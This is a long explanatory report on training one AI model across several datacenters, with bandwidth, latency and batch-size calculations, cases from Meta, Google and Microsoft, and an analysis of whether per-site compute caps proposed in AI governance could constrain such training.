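# Training one AI model across several datacenters, and whether caps on each site can limit it

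## What is a per-site compute cap, and how is one model trained on many chips?

A per-site compute cap is a limit on how much computing capacity one datacenter may hold. It is one of several proposals to slow or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems by regulating hardware. A government or treaty body would count the accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs) in a building or campus and forbid more than a set number. Because chips differ in speed, the total is usually measured in H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second, and a chip twice as fast counts as two.

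Training a large model takes thousands of these chips working together, and for a long time that meant putting them in one place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI hardware, finds that most of these methods assume training happens in centralized, identifiable datacenters. How much a per-site cap limits training depends on what data the chips must exchange as they work, and how quickly.

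### What happens in one training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output text. A training run finds good values for these parameters over a very large number of small steps.

In each step the chips take a batch, a large sample of text cut into tokens (word fragments), and run the model on it, predicting every token from the ones before. They measure how wrong the predictions were. Then they work backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Last, they combine the gradients from all parts of the batch and update the parameters. If K groups of chips have each processed an equal share of the batch, the update in its simplest form is

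new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

where g₁ is the gradient that group 1 computed, and so on, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The average over equal shares equals the average over the whole batch, so the K groups arrive at the same update that a single enormous machine would have made. Real runs use a more elaborate rule that also remembers past gradients, but it starts from the same average. Training in which all the chips combine their gradients at every step before going on is synchronous training.

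Batches can be very large. The largest used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was 63 million tokens, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI.

One chip cannot train a large model, because the model does not fit in its memory and the work would take far too long. Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs, calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes (GB) for the parameters alone, at 2 bytes each, and roughly 980 GB once the update rule's own records are in memory. An H100 holds 80 GB, so even this mid-sized model needs at least 13 of them. Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Epoch AI assumes that chips in a real run reach 30% of their nominal speed,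 and at that rate one H100 would need about 4,000 years. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs in one building, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's training infrastructure, and at the same rate they would need about three months.

### Two ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes a different share of the batch. The replicas compute gradients separately, exchange them, and make the same update, so they stay identical. The volume of traffic depends on the number of parameters and does not increase with a larger batch.

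Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among groups of chips. The first group holds the early layers and passes its intermediate results to the group holding the next layers, and so on. After the last group computes the error, corrections travel back through the groups in reverse order. To keep every group busy, engineers cut the batch into small pieces and feed them through one after another. In this method, traffic grows with the amount of text in the batch, because every token's intermediate results must cross each boundary between groups.

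Pipeline traffic is also more sensitive to delay. A group of chips cannot start on a piece of text until the previous group's results arrive, and any transfer time that doesn't overlap with other computation lengthens the step. With data parallelism, Li and colleagues explain, the chips can start exchanging each layer's gradients as soon as that layer is finished, while they are still computing the gradients of the layers before it.

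Developers combine data and pipeline parallelism with tensor parallelism, which splits individual multiplications across chips and needs the fastest connections of the three. When Meta began training across buildings with its Llama 4 models, it used data parallelism between buildings, pipeline parallelism inside each building, and tensor parallelism within smaller zones. A different arrangement can be better for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Adding sub-networks adds parameters, and therefore gradients to exchange, and Li and colleagues found that pipeline parallelism then becomes the better choice for the long links.

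### Bandwidth, latency and three levels of network

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second, here in gigabits (Gbps) or terabits (Tbps, a thousand Gbps). Latency is the time a signal takes to arrive. Over long distances, the speed of light in glass determines it, at about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber. Engineers can increase bandwidth by adding fiber or better equipment, but they can't reduce latency below that limit.

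The chips in a large run are connected by a hierarchy of networks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Scale Up, Scale Out Get a New Partner* gives the industry's names for the three levels: scale-up connects chips within a rack, scale-out connects racks within a datacenter, and scale-across connects one datacenter to another. Capacity per chip shrinks at each level. In a current Nvidia rack of 72 chips, each chip has 400 Gbps for traffic that leaves the rack, or 28.8 Tbps for the whole rack. Farther out, many chips share links that could not carry all their traffic at once. The ratio of what the chips could send to what the shared link can carry is called oversubscription. Li and colleagues give a ratio of 2 to 4 between zones about 5 km apart, with a latency of 20 to 30 microseconds, and the fiber alone would account for nearly all of that latency. Between buildings tens or hundreds of kilometers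 apart, the ratio starts at about 3 and the latency at 50 microseconds.

For example, two buildings 20 km apart might each have 1,000 chips with 400 Gbps per chip, so that each building's chips could together send 400 Tbps. They train the 70-billion-parameter model with data parallelism on batches of 7 million tokens, and the computing in each step takes 5 seconds. Each building first adds up the gradients of its own replicas, so only one combined gradient of 140 GB (1.12 terabits) has to cross in each direction.

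| Link between the buildings | Oversubscription | Time to send the gradient | Length of a step if computing waits for the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Tbps | 8 to 1 | 0.02 s | 5.02 s |
| 1 Tbps | 400 to 1 | 1.1 s | 6.1 s |
| 0.1 Tbps | 4,000 to 1 | 11 s | 16 s |

Latency adds 0.0001 seconds to each row, and would add 0.005 seconds if the buildings were 1,000 km apart. The last column is a worst case, because chips can send much of the data while they compute. This overlap could keep nearly all of the 1.1 seconds in the middle row from slowing training. In the bottom row, the transfer takes longer than the computation, so chips would sit idle for part of the time under any schedule.

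The two buildings could instead split the model between them as a pipeline, with each token crossing the boundary as a list of 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each. Seven million tokens would then create about 115 GB of traffic in each direction, close to the gradient's 140 GB. Doubling the batch would double the pipeline traffic but leave the gradient the same size.

### What a cap would limit, and why anyone proposes one

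A cap has to define what counts as one site. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of large AI datacenters, counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one site, whether or not a network connects them. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is under 10 km. A cap applied to each building would permit much more computing power than the same cap applied to each campus. Below, "site" means whatever building or campus the cap treats as a single facility.

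The cap then limits the speed of that facility. It doesn't directly limit the size of a training run, but a site with a fixed number of chips takes longer to complete a larger run, and a big enough run would take impractically long. The following table shows how long training runs would take at one site working alone at 30% of nominal speed. The largest is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI described at the time as the largest run to date.

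| Training run | Operations | One site of 16 H100-equivalents | One site of 50,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in a 2025 draft treaty | 10^24 | 6.6 years | 19 hours |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 250 years | 29 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 3,300 years | 13 months |

The draft treaty in the first row comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The second ban is there to make the first enforceable. Inspectors can watch what chips do in those facilities, and anyone who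 trains elsewhere would have too few chips in one place to finish a run that large in a reasonable time.

Regulating sites is attractive because they are hard to hide, whereas a training run is a computation that satellite images cannot show. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for monitoring computing hardware partly because large-scale AI development needs big clusters, whose physical bulk makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Rahman argues that developers cannot hide the largest sites at all, because satellites can photograph the buildings and grid operators can see the power use. Epoch AI already finds sites through news reports and satellite images, and estimates their capacity with the help of permits and company disclosures. As 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes, one of its best clues is cooling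 equipment, which is too bulky to fit indoors and from which its researchers infer how much power a site draws.

A developer can use more than one site to get around a per-site cap. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call it imprecise to ask whether a given datacenter has enough chips for a large run, because 100,000 H100s, which would likely be detectable in one place, could instead be split among 20 datacenters of 5,000. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters in response, but says this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. A fixed cap would also allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold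 each year, so a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to shrink at the same rate.

### Does any law or treaty cap site size?

As of December 2026, no law or treaty in force appears to cap a site's computing capacity. The AI laws that use a compute threshold apply it to the training run rather than to the site. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations must undergo safety evaluations, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers who train with more than 10^26.

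New York comes nearest to a per-site compute cap. In July 2026 it imposed a one-year freeze on new datacenters that draw 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide freeze in the United States (Stanciuc, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*, 2026). At the ratio of power to chips in Epoch AI's analysis, 50 megawatts would supply roughly 18,000 of Nvidia's recent accelerators, so the freeze acts somewhat like a cap on new sites in one state for one year. But its purpose is to protect the environment and the power grid while the state writes rules, according to Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), and it doesn't restrict how developers connect the sites they already own. California passed seven datacenter laws in September 2026, covering reporting, water and electricity use, environmental review and the allocation of costs, according to National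 Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers*.

International rules are more limited. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which legal scholars regard as the first binding treaty on the subject, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

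### When a cap binds

A cap binds if it makes a forbidden training run impossible, or much slower, more expensive or easier to detect. Whether a cap binds depends on the run. A limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents per site would not bind on a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B's, which one permitted site could finish in a month. A run of 5 × 10^28 operations, the size Epoch AI imagines for a 10-gigawatt project, would take the same site about a century, so the cap would bind unless the developer could link many sites to train one model.

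How a developer would get around a cap depends on how low it is. Under a high cap of tens of thousands of chips or more per site, a developer who wants 100,000 H100-equivalents needs two sites of 50,000. Both are large, expensive and visible from orbit, and the owner can afford to run plenty of fiber between them. Under a very low cap, such as 16 chips per site, the same total takes 6,250 sites, each with about $500,000 worth of chips at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give. Nobody would secretly lay private fiber to that many places, so the developer would have to rely on something like ordinary internet connections. Clusters this small are also harder for inspectors to find because they escape thermal and electrical detection, and Rahman expects enforcement to fall back on monitoring network traffic and on people who see the hardware in person.

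## Who already trains one model across several datacenters?

Google trained one model across several datacenters as early as 2023, and Meta has since used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings for a single run. Both companies did this because they wanted more chips than one building could power and house, and neither had a cap to avoid.

Google and Meta have published accounts of finished training runs that spanned datacenters or buildings, but for longer distances, companies have mostly announced network links and how they hope to use them. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have named a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that it pretrained across regions hundreds of kilometers apart. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

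### Buildings on one campus

Meta has published the most detail. Its training clusters grew from 4,000 GPUs to 24,000 and then to 129,000 in less than two years, according to Meta's *Networking at the Heart of AI* (2025). ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training*, a summary of a talk by Meta, reports that the 24,000-GPU cluster filled one building and that Meta had to remove every non-AI server there to make room. The next cluster was too big for any one building, so Meta spread it over five, with four data halls in each.

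According to Converge Digest, a trade publication, Meta needed enough power and cooling for 129,000 H100s, so it emptied five working datacenters that stood side by side and moved their workloads elsewhere. It also dug new fiber trenches, quadrupled the network capacity and designed robots to move the racks.

Meta pretrained its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 GPUs across buildings, apparently on this cluster. Li and colleagues put the oversubscription between buildings at 3 to 8, meaning the chips in a building can send 3 to 8 times as much data as the links out of it can carry. That still implies very large links. If each of five buildings held 20,000 H100s with 400 Gbps per chip, the chips in one building could send 8 petabits per second (Pbps, or 1,000 Tbps), and the links out of it would carry 1 to 2.7 Pbps.

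Only 11.3% of the run's total traffic crossed between buildings, because the long links carried just the data-parallel traffic. The buildings depended on each other despite this low share. The run was synchronous, so cutting the links would have stopped it.

Li and colleagues measured a 99th-percentile latency (the time within which 99% of the traffic arrives) of only 85 microseconds between buildings, against 40 inside one. If fiber alone caused the extra 45 microseconds, the buildings would be 9 km apart, but additional switches and queues also add delay, so the buildings were probably much closer. Li and colleagues also report that Meta has run jobs of this size with high GPU utilization ever since. This is the developer's own account, but it describes production runs rather than a demonstration.

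Whether this run used one site or five depends on how a cap defines a site. Epoch AI's rule of thumb would count it as one. A cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents per campus would have forbidden the cluster, but the same cap per building would have allowed it unchanged, since each building held about 20,000 to 26,000 chips.

### Campuses tens of kilometers apart

Google's runs are older and probably covered longer distances, but the company has published less about them. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) describes how Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, in multiple datacenters on TPUv4 chips, which it installs in "SuperPods" of 4,096. The team split the model among the chips inside each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods, as Meta later did with its buildings. Google's compiler, which turns the model into instructions for the chips, scheduled the transfers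 in advance to overlap with computing as much as possible. The team found the network between datacenters fast enough for ordinary synchronous training.

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple datacenters, on newer hardware. The run used synchronous data parallelism over several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each (Gemini Team, 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). Hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour, but training continued on the remaining chips at about 97% of full speed while the failed part recovered. The team reports that the chips were computing 93.4% of the time. It attributes the rest to reconfiguring after failures and to rare cases in which automatic recovery didn't work, and none of it to waiting for other datacenters. I would not rely on this too heavily, since the 93.4% could include some waiting.

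The Gemini Team did not publish the number of pods, the distance between the datacenters or the capacity of the links. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has said Google trained Gemini at several sites, with several clusters at each. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) give the best clue to the distance in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that Google's software could split a synchronous run among several campuses in one region, and described two regions where Google was building for this. One has three sites about 15 miles (24 km) apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln. The other has three campuses around Columbus, Ohio. If Google trained Gemini in a region like these, it has already done what a campus-level cap would need to prevent, but the location is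 an inference.

Meta is now building links over similar distances. According to Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), its planned GPU clusters no longer fit on existing campuses, even with undeveloped and neighboring land. Latency hurts performance, so Meta looks for new sites close to the old ones and widens the search until the region has enough capacity. Links longer than 10 km combine 64 wavelengths (colors of laser light) on one fiber pair. Each wavelength carries 800 Gbps, so the pair carries 51.2 Tbps. The first links are under about 150 km, short enough to need no amplifier stations along the way. Meta says one such connection between two sites has twice the capacity of the global backbone it built over the previous ten years.

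Prometheus is the first gigawatt-scale cluster to use Meta's new network layer, and its tens of thousands of GPUs will occupy several buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 Pbps between two "regions", Meta's word for groups of datacenter buildings. At 51.2 Tbps per fiber pair, that would take 313 to 938 fiber pairs. The links would hardly restrict a cluster of this size, because even 16 Pbps would let 40,000 chips send 400 Gbps each at the same time. Meta had not finished Prometheus in February 2026, so these numbers describe a design, not a training run.

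A smaller link has been tested for performance, though only the companies selling it have published results. WhiteFiber, an AI infrastructure company, connected two datacenters 83 km apart with equipment from the networking firm DriveNets. In *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*, Haim, DriveNets' director of product marketing, puts the capacity at 136 Tbps in one direction and the latency at 0.9 milliseconds, close to the 0.83 milliseconds that light needs for the round trip. Haim writes that training ran nearly as fast across the two sites as within one.

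DriveNets (2026) ran a small test that compared two GPU racks at the same site with two racks at different sites. If a rack held 32 chips at 400 Gbps each, it could send at most 13 Tbps, about a tenth of what the link can carry. The result therefore suggests that an extra 0.9 milliseconds does little harm, but it doesn't show how the link behaves when thousands of chips share it. In July 2026, DriveNets called the system a live commercial network, but on the same day WhiteFiber (2026) described the work as initial R&D testing, with a commercial launch to follow. Both companies gave the link's capacity as 111.2 Tbps, and the 136 Tbps figure comes from Haim's article. Even 136 Tbps is the full output of only 340 chips, so a large cluster would need many such links or a high oversubscription ratio.

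### Regions hundreds of kilometers apart

Microsoft's Fairwater project is the best-known attempt to join AI datacenters in different regions. One site is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and the other is near Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away, according to GeekWire. Light in fiber takes at least 5.5 milliseconds to cover that distance, about 65 times the latency between Meta's buildings.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* announced the link between its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites in November 2025, a month after the Atlanta site began operating. Microsoft did not finish the first Wisconsin datacenter until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, a Russian trade report on the opening, reports hundreds of thousands of Nvidia systems there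 and confirms the connection to the Georgia site.

Microsoft has said more about the length of its fiber than about its capacity. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* reports 120,000 new "fiber miles" across the United States in one year, counting each strand in a cable separately. If all of that fiber ran along a 700-mile route, it would make about 170 strands, or 85 pairs, which could carry 4.4 Pbps at Meta's 51.2 Tbps per pair. The real figure for Wisconsin–Atlanta is presumably lower, because Microsoft spread the new fiber over the whole country. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said at a company conference in 2025 that the AI network as a whole supported up to 400 Tbps. At the 800 Gbps per chip that Microsoft gives for Fairwater, 100,000 chips could send 80 Pbps. The network would then be oversubscribed 200 to 1, far beyond the 16 to 1 that Li and colleagues tried on Meta's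 test bed.

Microsoft says that the sites will work together to train new models, and it lists OpenAI and its own AI Superintelligence Team among the users, but it did not name any frontier model that it had trained over the link between them. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, said in the November announcement that developers need to be able to train across regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". He seems to be describing a goal rather than something Microsoft had already done.

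Microsoft also uses the word "training" broadly, to cover pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores), evaluation and the generation of synthetic data. By that definition, a company could pretrain a model in Wisconsin while generating synthetic text for it in Atlanta, and fairly say that both sites were training one model. The Atlanta site would send only text and would not have to exchange gradients at every step, so an ordinary network link would be enough.

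OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, but those clusters could have been in neighboring buildings or in different states. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to connect very large campuses and run training across the country. Two years later the fiber exists, but no specific model has been identified as trained over it. Meta is at an earlier stage. Li and colleagues describe training across regions more than 200 km apart as the next step after Llama 4, and Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports a plan for millions of GPUs in several regions.

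Smaller experiments have spanned much greater distances. Nvidia has tested training between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, and other groups have trained models over the public internet. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) pretrained one model on three supercomputers on two continents, up to 7,400 km apart. Each machine trained its own copy of the model for many steps before combining results with the others, so the run needed little bandwidth. The model had 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the 70-billion-parameter example in the previous section, and performed worse than one trained at a single location. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the single-location model (lower is better). Palanciyan and colleagues call the method "operational rather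 than competitive".

| Case | Chips | Distance | Capacity between sites | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | Pods of 4,096, total unpublished | Unpublished, probably within a region | Unpublished | Finished model | *Gemini* |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Pods of 8,960, total unpublished | Unpublished, probably within a region | Unpublished | Finished model | *Gemini 2.5* |
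| Llama 4, 2025 | Over 100,000 | Neighboring buildings | 3:1 to 8:1 oversubscription | Finished model | Li and colleagues |
| Prometheus | Tens of thousands | Several buildings in one region | 16–48 Pbps per pair of regions | Unfinished in February 2026 | Meta |
| WhiteFiber, 2026 | One rack per site in the test | 83 km | 111–136 Tbps | Vendor's test | Haim, WhiteFiber |
| Fairwater, 2025–26 | Hundreds of thousands per site | About 1,100 km | Up to 400 Tbps for the whole network | Linked, no model named | Microsoft, GeekWire |
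| Three supercomputers, 2026 | Unpublished | Up to 7,400 km | Little needed | Small research model | Palanciyan and colleagues |

The list favors companies that publish papers about their networks. The absence of xAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers is only weak evidence that they haven't trained across regions, because a developer that had done so and kept its method secret would also be missing.

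### Why developers spread out, and why they would rather not

Companies train one model across several datacenters mainly because of electricity. Li and colleagues write that grid constraints keep single locations from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs in synchronous training, and that power, grid and cooling limits determine how far apart the buildings are. Patel and colleagues also point to construction times and permits. Microsoft cites land and power as its reasons for building the second Fairwater site so far from the first, and GeekWire notes that spreading the load means the company doesn't depend on the energy available in one part of the country.

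Linking sites also lets a developer use hardware it already owns. Microsoft says its network joins supercomputers of different generations into one system. The sites can also differ in size. In an example from Patel and colleagues, one campus has 100,000 GPUs and another has 75,000. The smaller campus processes a batch about 75% as large, and the developer takes a weighted average when combining the results. A developer working under a cap could combine sites the same way, whatever capacity each was allowed.

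Developers nevertheless seem to be putting off training over long distances. Epoch AI concluded that a 10-gigawatt training run spread over many sites is technically feasible, but it expects companies to build single campuses of several gigawatts first. Microsoft even gave its Fairwater buildings two stories partly to shorten the cables between racks. A bigger campus avoids most of the work of connecting separate sites. Meta usually has to dig to get enough fiber between its sites, and it considers itself fortunate that its first links need no amplifier stations, which would be large and would need their own planning permits.

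Single campuses are also still growing. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia and is working hard to calm local opposition. At the power-to-chip ratio used for New York's freeze in the previous section, 3.2 gigawatts would supply about 1.15 million recent accelerators, roughly ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 4. As long as a developer can get a campus that large, it has little reason to pretrain across regions, which may be why nobody has announced doing it.

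A per-site cap would take that option away. Developers would then have to rely on links between sites much sooner, but power shortages have already pushed them to build some. Zayo, a US fiber company, is also building more than 8,000 miles of long-distance fiber with Nvidia as an early customer, according to Casper (2026), in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*. The project includes six entirely new long-distance routes, and Zayo will sell the capacity that Nvidia doesn't use to other customers.

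## What bandwidth and delay does training across sites require?

In synchronous data parallelism, no site can start the next step until it has the average of every site's gradients. The sites therefore have to exchange and average their gradients in a small fraction of the time a step takes. The bandwidth this requires depends mostly on the number of parameters and the length of a step, which usually matter much more than the distance between sites.

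### Combining gradients around a ring

The sites could send their gradients to one central site, which would add them up and send back the result. With 23 sites, the central site's links would have to carry 22 full gradients in each direction. Developers avoid this with a ring all-reduce, in which each site exchanges data only with its two neighbors. An all-reduce is any operation that adds up numbers held by many machines and gives all of them the total.

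In the version that Epoch AI uses, the sites split the gradient into one piece per site and assign each site a different piece. To add up a piece, the sites farthest from the assigned site send their numbers to the next site toward it, which adds its own numbers and passes on the partial sum. Partial sums reach the assigned site from both sides, and the total travels back out the same way. All the pieces move at once, so every link carries data in both directions.

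With M sites, each link carries (M − 1)/M of a gradient each way, which is three quarters for 4 sites and 96% for 23. Adding sites therefore hardly increases the traffic on each link. If the gradient takes 16 bits per parameter, the time to combine it is about

time = (16 × N) / B + 5 microseconds × L

where N is the number of parameters, B is the bandwidth of each link in bits per second, and L is the length of the ring in kilometers. The second term is the time for one lap, half of it inward and half outward. Switches add about 28 microseconds per site, less than a millisecond for 23 sites.

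B has to be the bandwidth of the slowest link, because the other links have to wait for it. It would take two cut links to split the group. If only one were cut, the sites would form a chain and the run would continue. They would send their partial sums to the site in the middle and get the totals back, with almost the same traffic per link as before.

*Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Palak, Reddy and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research paper, gives a similar formula for the time, 4 × N × (M − 1) / (M × B), with B in bytes per second. The 4 is 2 bytes per parameter, sent once to add up the gradient and once to distribute the total. This is twice the traffic in the formula above, because the simple ring sends everything in one direction and leaves half of each link's capacity unused.

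### Batch size determines how often sites exchange gradients

Sites exchange gradients once per step. If the chips process text at a fixed rate, doubling the batch size doubles the length of each step, so the sites exchange gradients half as often, and the gradient stays the same size. A developer with slow links therefore wants large batches.

Larger batches eventually stop helping. A gradient is an estimate, from a sample of text, of how the model should change. More text makes the estimate more accurate, but beyond some point the extra text mostly repeats what the rest of the batch has already shown. The critical batch size marks this point. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, a study from the chip company Cerebras, use the formula

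D = D_min × (1 + b / b_crit)

where D is the number of tokens a run needs to reach a given quality with batch size b, D_min is the number it needs with very small batches, and b_crit is the critical batch size. At the critical size, a run needs twice the minimum data. At four times the critical size it needs five times the minimum, and in exchange the number of steps falls by only about 38%.

Bergsma and colleagues found, in tests on small models, that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the dataset size. A run on four times as much text can use batches twice as large, so longer runs can work with somewhat slower links.

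### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example

In 2025, Epoch AI worked out what a very large training run across many sites would need. It imagined 23 datacenters near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million GPUs. In about 100 days, they would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them used for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had 2 trillion parameters and was trained on over 30 trillion tokens.

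The calculation goes as follows:

1. Extrapolating from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens.
2. The run then takes 2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion, or about 1.8 million steps. Over 100 days, that leaves 4.8 seconds per step.
3. Epoch AI allows 5% of each step for combining gradients, or about 240 milliseconds (ms). Even if the chips sat idle during all of that time, the run would take only 5 days longer.
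4. The gradient is 72 trillion × 16 bits, or 1.15 petabits.
5. Light needs 24 ms to travel 4,800 km of fiber.
6. That leaves about 216 ms for sending 1.15 petabits, which takes at least 5.3 Pbps.

Epoch AI rounds the bandwidth up to 6 Pbps in each direction between neighboring sites. At that rate, sending the data takes about 190 ms, and the whole exchange takes about 220 ms. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries 200 Tbps, a thirtieth of that bandwidth.

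The table below changes the bandwidth and the distance separately, with the other numbers as in Epoch AI's example.

| Bandwidth per link | Length of the ring | Sending | Travel | Total | Share of a 4.8 s step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Pbps | 4,800 km | 192 ms | 24 ms | 216 ms | 4.5% |
| 6 Pbps | 9,600 km | 192 ms | 48 ms | 240 ms | 5% |
| 6 Pbps | 40,000 km | 192 ms | 200 ms | 392 ms | 8% |
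| 3 Pbps | 4,800 km | 384 ms | 24 ms | 408 ms | 8.5% |
| 0.6 Pbps | 4,800 km | 1,920 ms | 24 ms | 1,944 ms | 40% |

Doubling the distance adds half a percentage point. A ring of fiber around the Earth would add about as much time as halving the bandwidth. So a rule that limited the bandwidth between sites could hinder a run like this far more than a rule that kept them far apart, which would have little effect.

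### How much fiber is 6 Pbps?

Epoch AI assumes the same capacity per fiber pair as in Meta's new links, 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbps, or 51.2 Tbps. The conversion is therefore

fiber pairs = bandwidth / 51.2 Tbps

and 6 Pbps takes about 120 pairs. The number would double with older equipment that puts 400 Gbps on each wavelength.

Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the datacenters. A cable with 288 fibers, which Epoch AI treats as the industry standard, could hold all 120 fiber pairs. Each site would need about 240 large switches to handle the traffic to its two neighbors, and every link would need 7,500 wavelengths, each with a transmitter and a receiver at both ends.

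The chips could easily fill these links. Even the smallest of the 23 sites would have about 1,530 racks of 72 GPUs, which could send 44 Pbps out of the racks, while the site's two links carry 12 Pbps. This oversubscription of about 4 to 1 is within the range that Meta had between buildings for Llama 4, which was between 3 to 1 and 8 to 1, so Epoch AI's network is not especially restricted.

Existing models need far less bandwidth than Epoch AI's example because they have fewer parameters, and bandwidth is proportional to the number of parameters. If their steps also lasted 4.8 seconds, Llama 4 Behemoth would need about 170 Tbps, or four fiber pairs, and Llama 3.1-405B would need 34 Tbps, less than one pair. WhiteFiber's test link carries at least 111 Tbps, more than three times what Llama 3.1-405B would need. A link cap would have to be far lower to constrain models of this size than to constrain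 Epoch AI's example.

Ordinary internet connections are much slower still. Epoch AI calculates that a 10 Gbps business connection with 100 ms of latency could send the gradients of a model with at most 560 million parameters in under a second. The example model has more than 100,000 times as many parameters.

### Distance also makes bandwidth harder to use

The formula assumes that the sites can use the link's full bandwidth, which becomes harder as the distance grows. A sender has to keep track of data until the receiver confirms that it arrived, and it can only track a limited amount at a time. The speed of one connection therefore can't exceed that amount divided by the round-trip delay.

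Palak and colleagues tested an ordinary internet-style connection between two machines. It carried 1,220 megabits per second at a delay of 10 ms, but only 293 at 40 ms. In both cases, about 1.5 megabytes were in flight (sent but not yet acknowledged), calculated by multiplying speed by delay. Li and colleagues describe a similar limit in an Nvidia network card that sends packets over many routes at once. The card can track 512 packets per connection, or about 2 megabytes, so one connection can carry at most 16 gigabits per second when the delay is 1 ms.

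Developers can get around the limit on each connection's speed by opening more connections. Palak and colleagues reached 5 Gbps between two machines this way. Neighboring sites in Epoch AI's ring are on average about 210 km apart, which gives a delay of 1 ms. Filling a 6 Pbps link at 16 Gbps per connection would take 375,000 connections, or two to three for each GPU at an average site. Running that many connections takes careful engineering, but no physical limit prevents it.

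Lost packets are a more serious problem, and Epoch AI may be too optimistic about them. It assumes that fiber corrupts about one bit in 10^15, so only about one packet per exchange would need resending, adding about 1 ms. But packets can also be lost in other ways, such as through congestion in switches. Li and colleagues report that Meta loses more than 20 times as many packets between regions as inside a building, and they cite loss rates of 0.1% to 10% for geographically distributed systems. A gradient of 1.15 petabits takes about 35 billion packets of 4 kilobytes. Even at 0.002%, the lowest nonzero loss rate in Li and colleagues' simulations, each exchange would lose about 700,000 packets.

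Many of these losses would happen at the same time on different connections, so the delays would not simply add up. But replacing lost data takes at least one round trip, so distance adds more delay than the 24 ms alone. Li and colleagues suggest sending redundant data in advance on links longer than about 20 km, so that the receiver can reconstruct anything lost. This uses some extra bandwidth.

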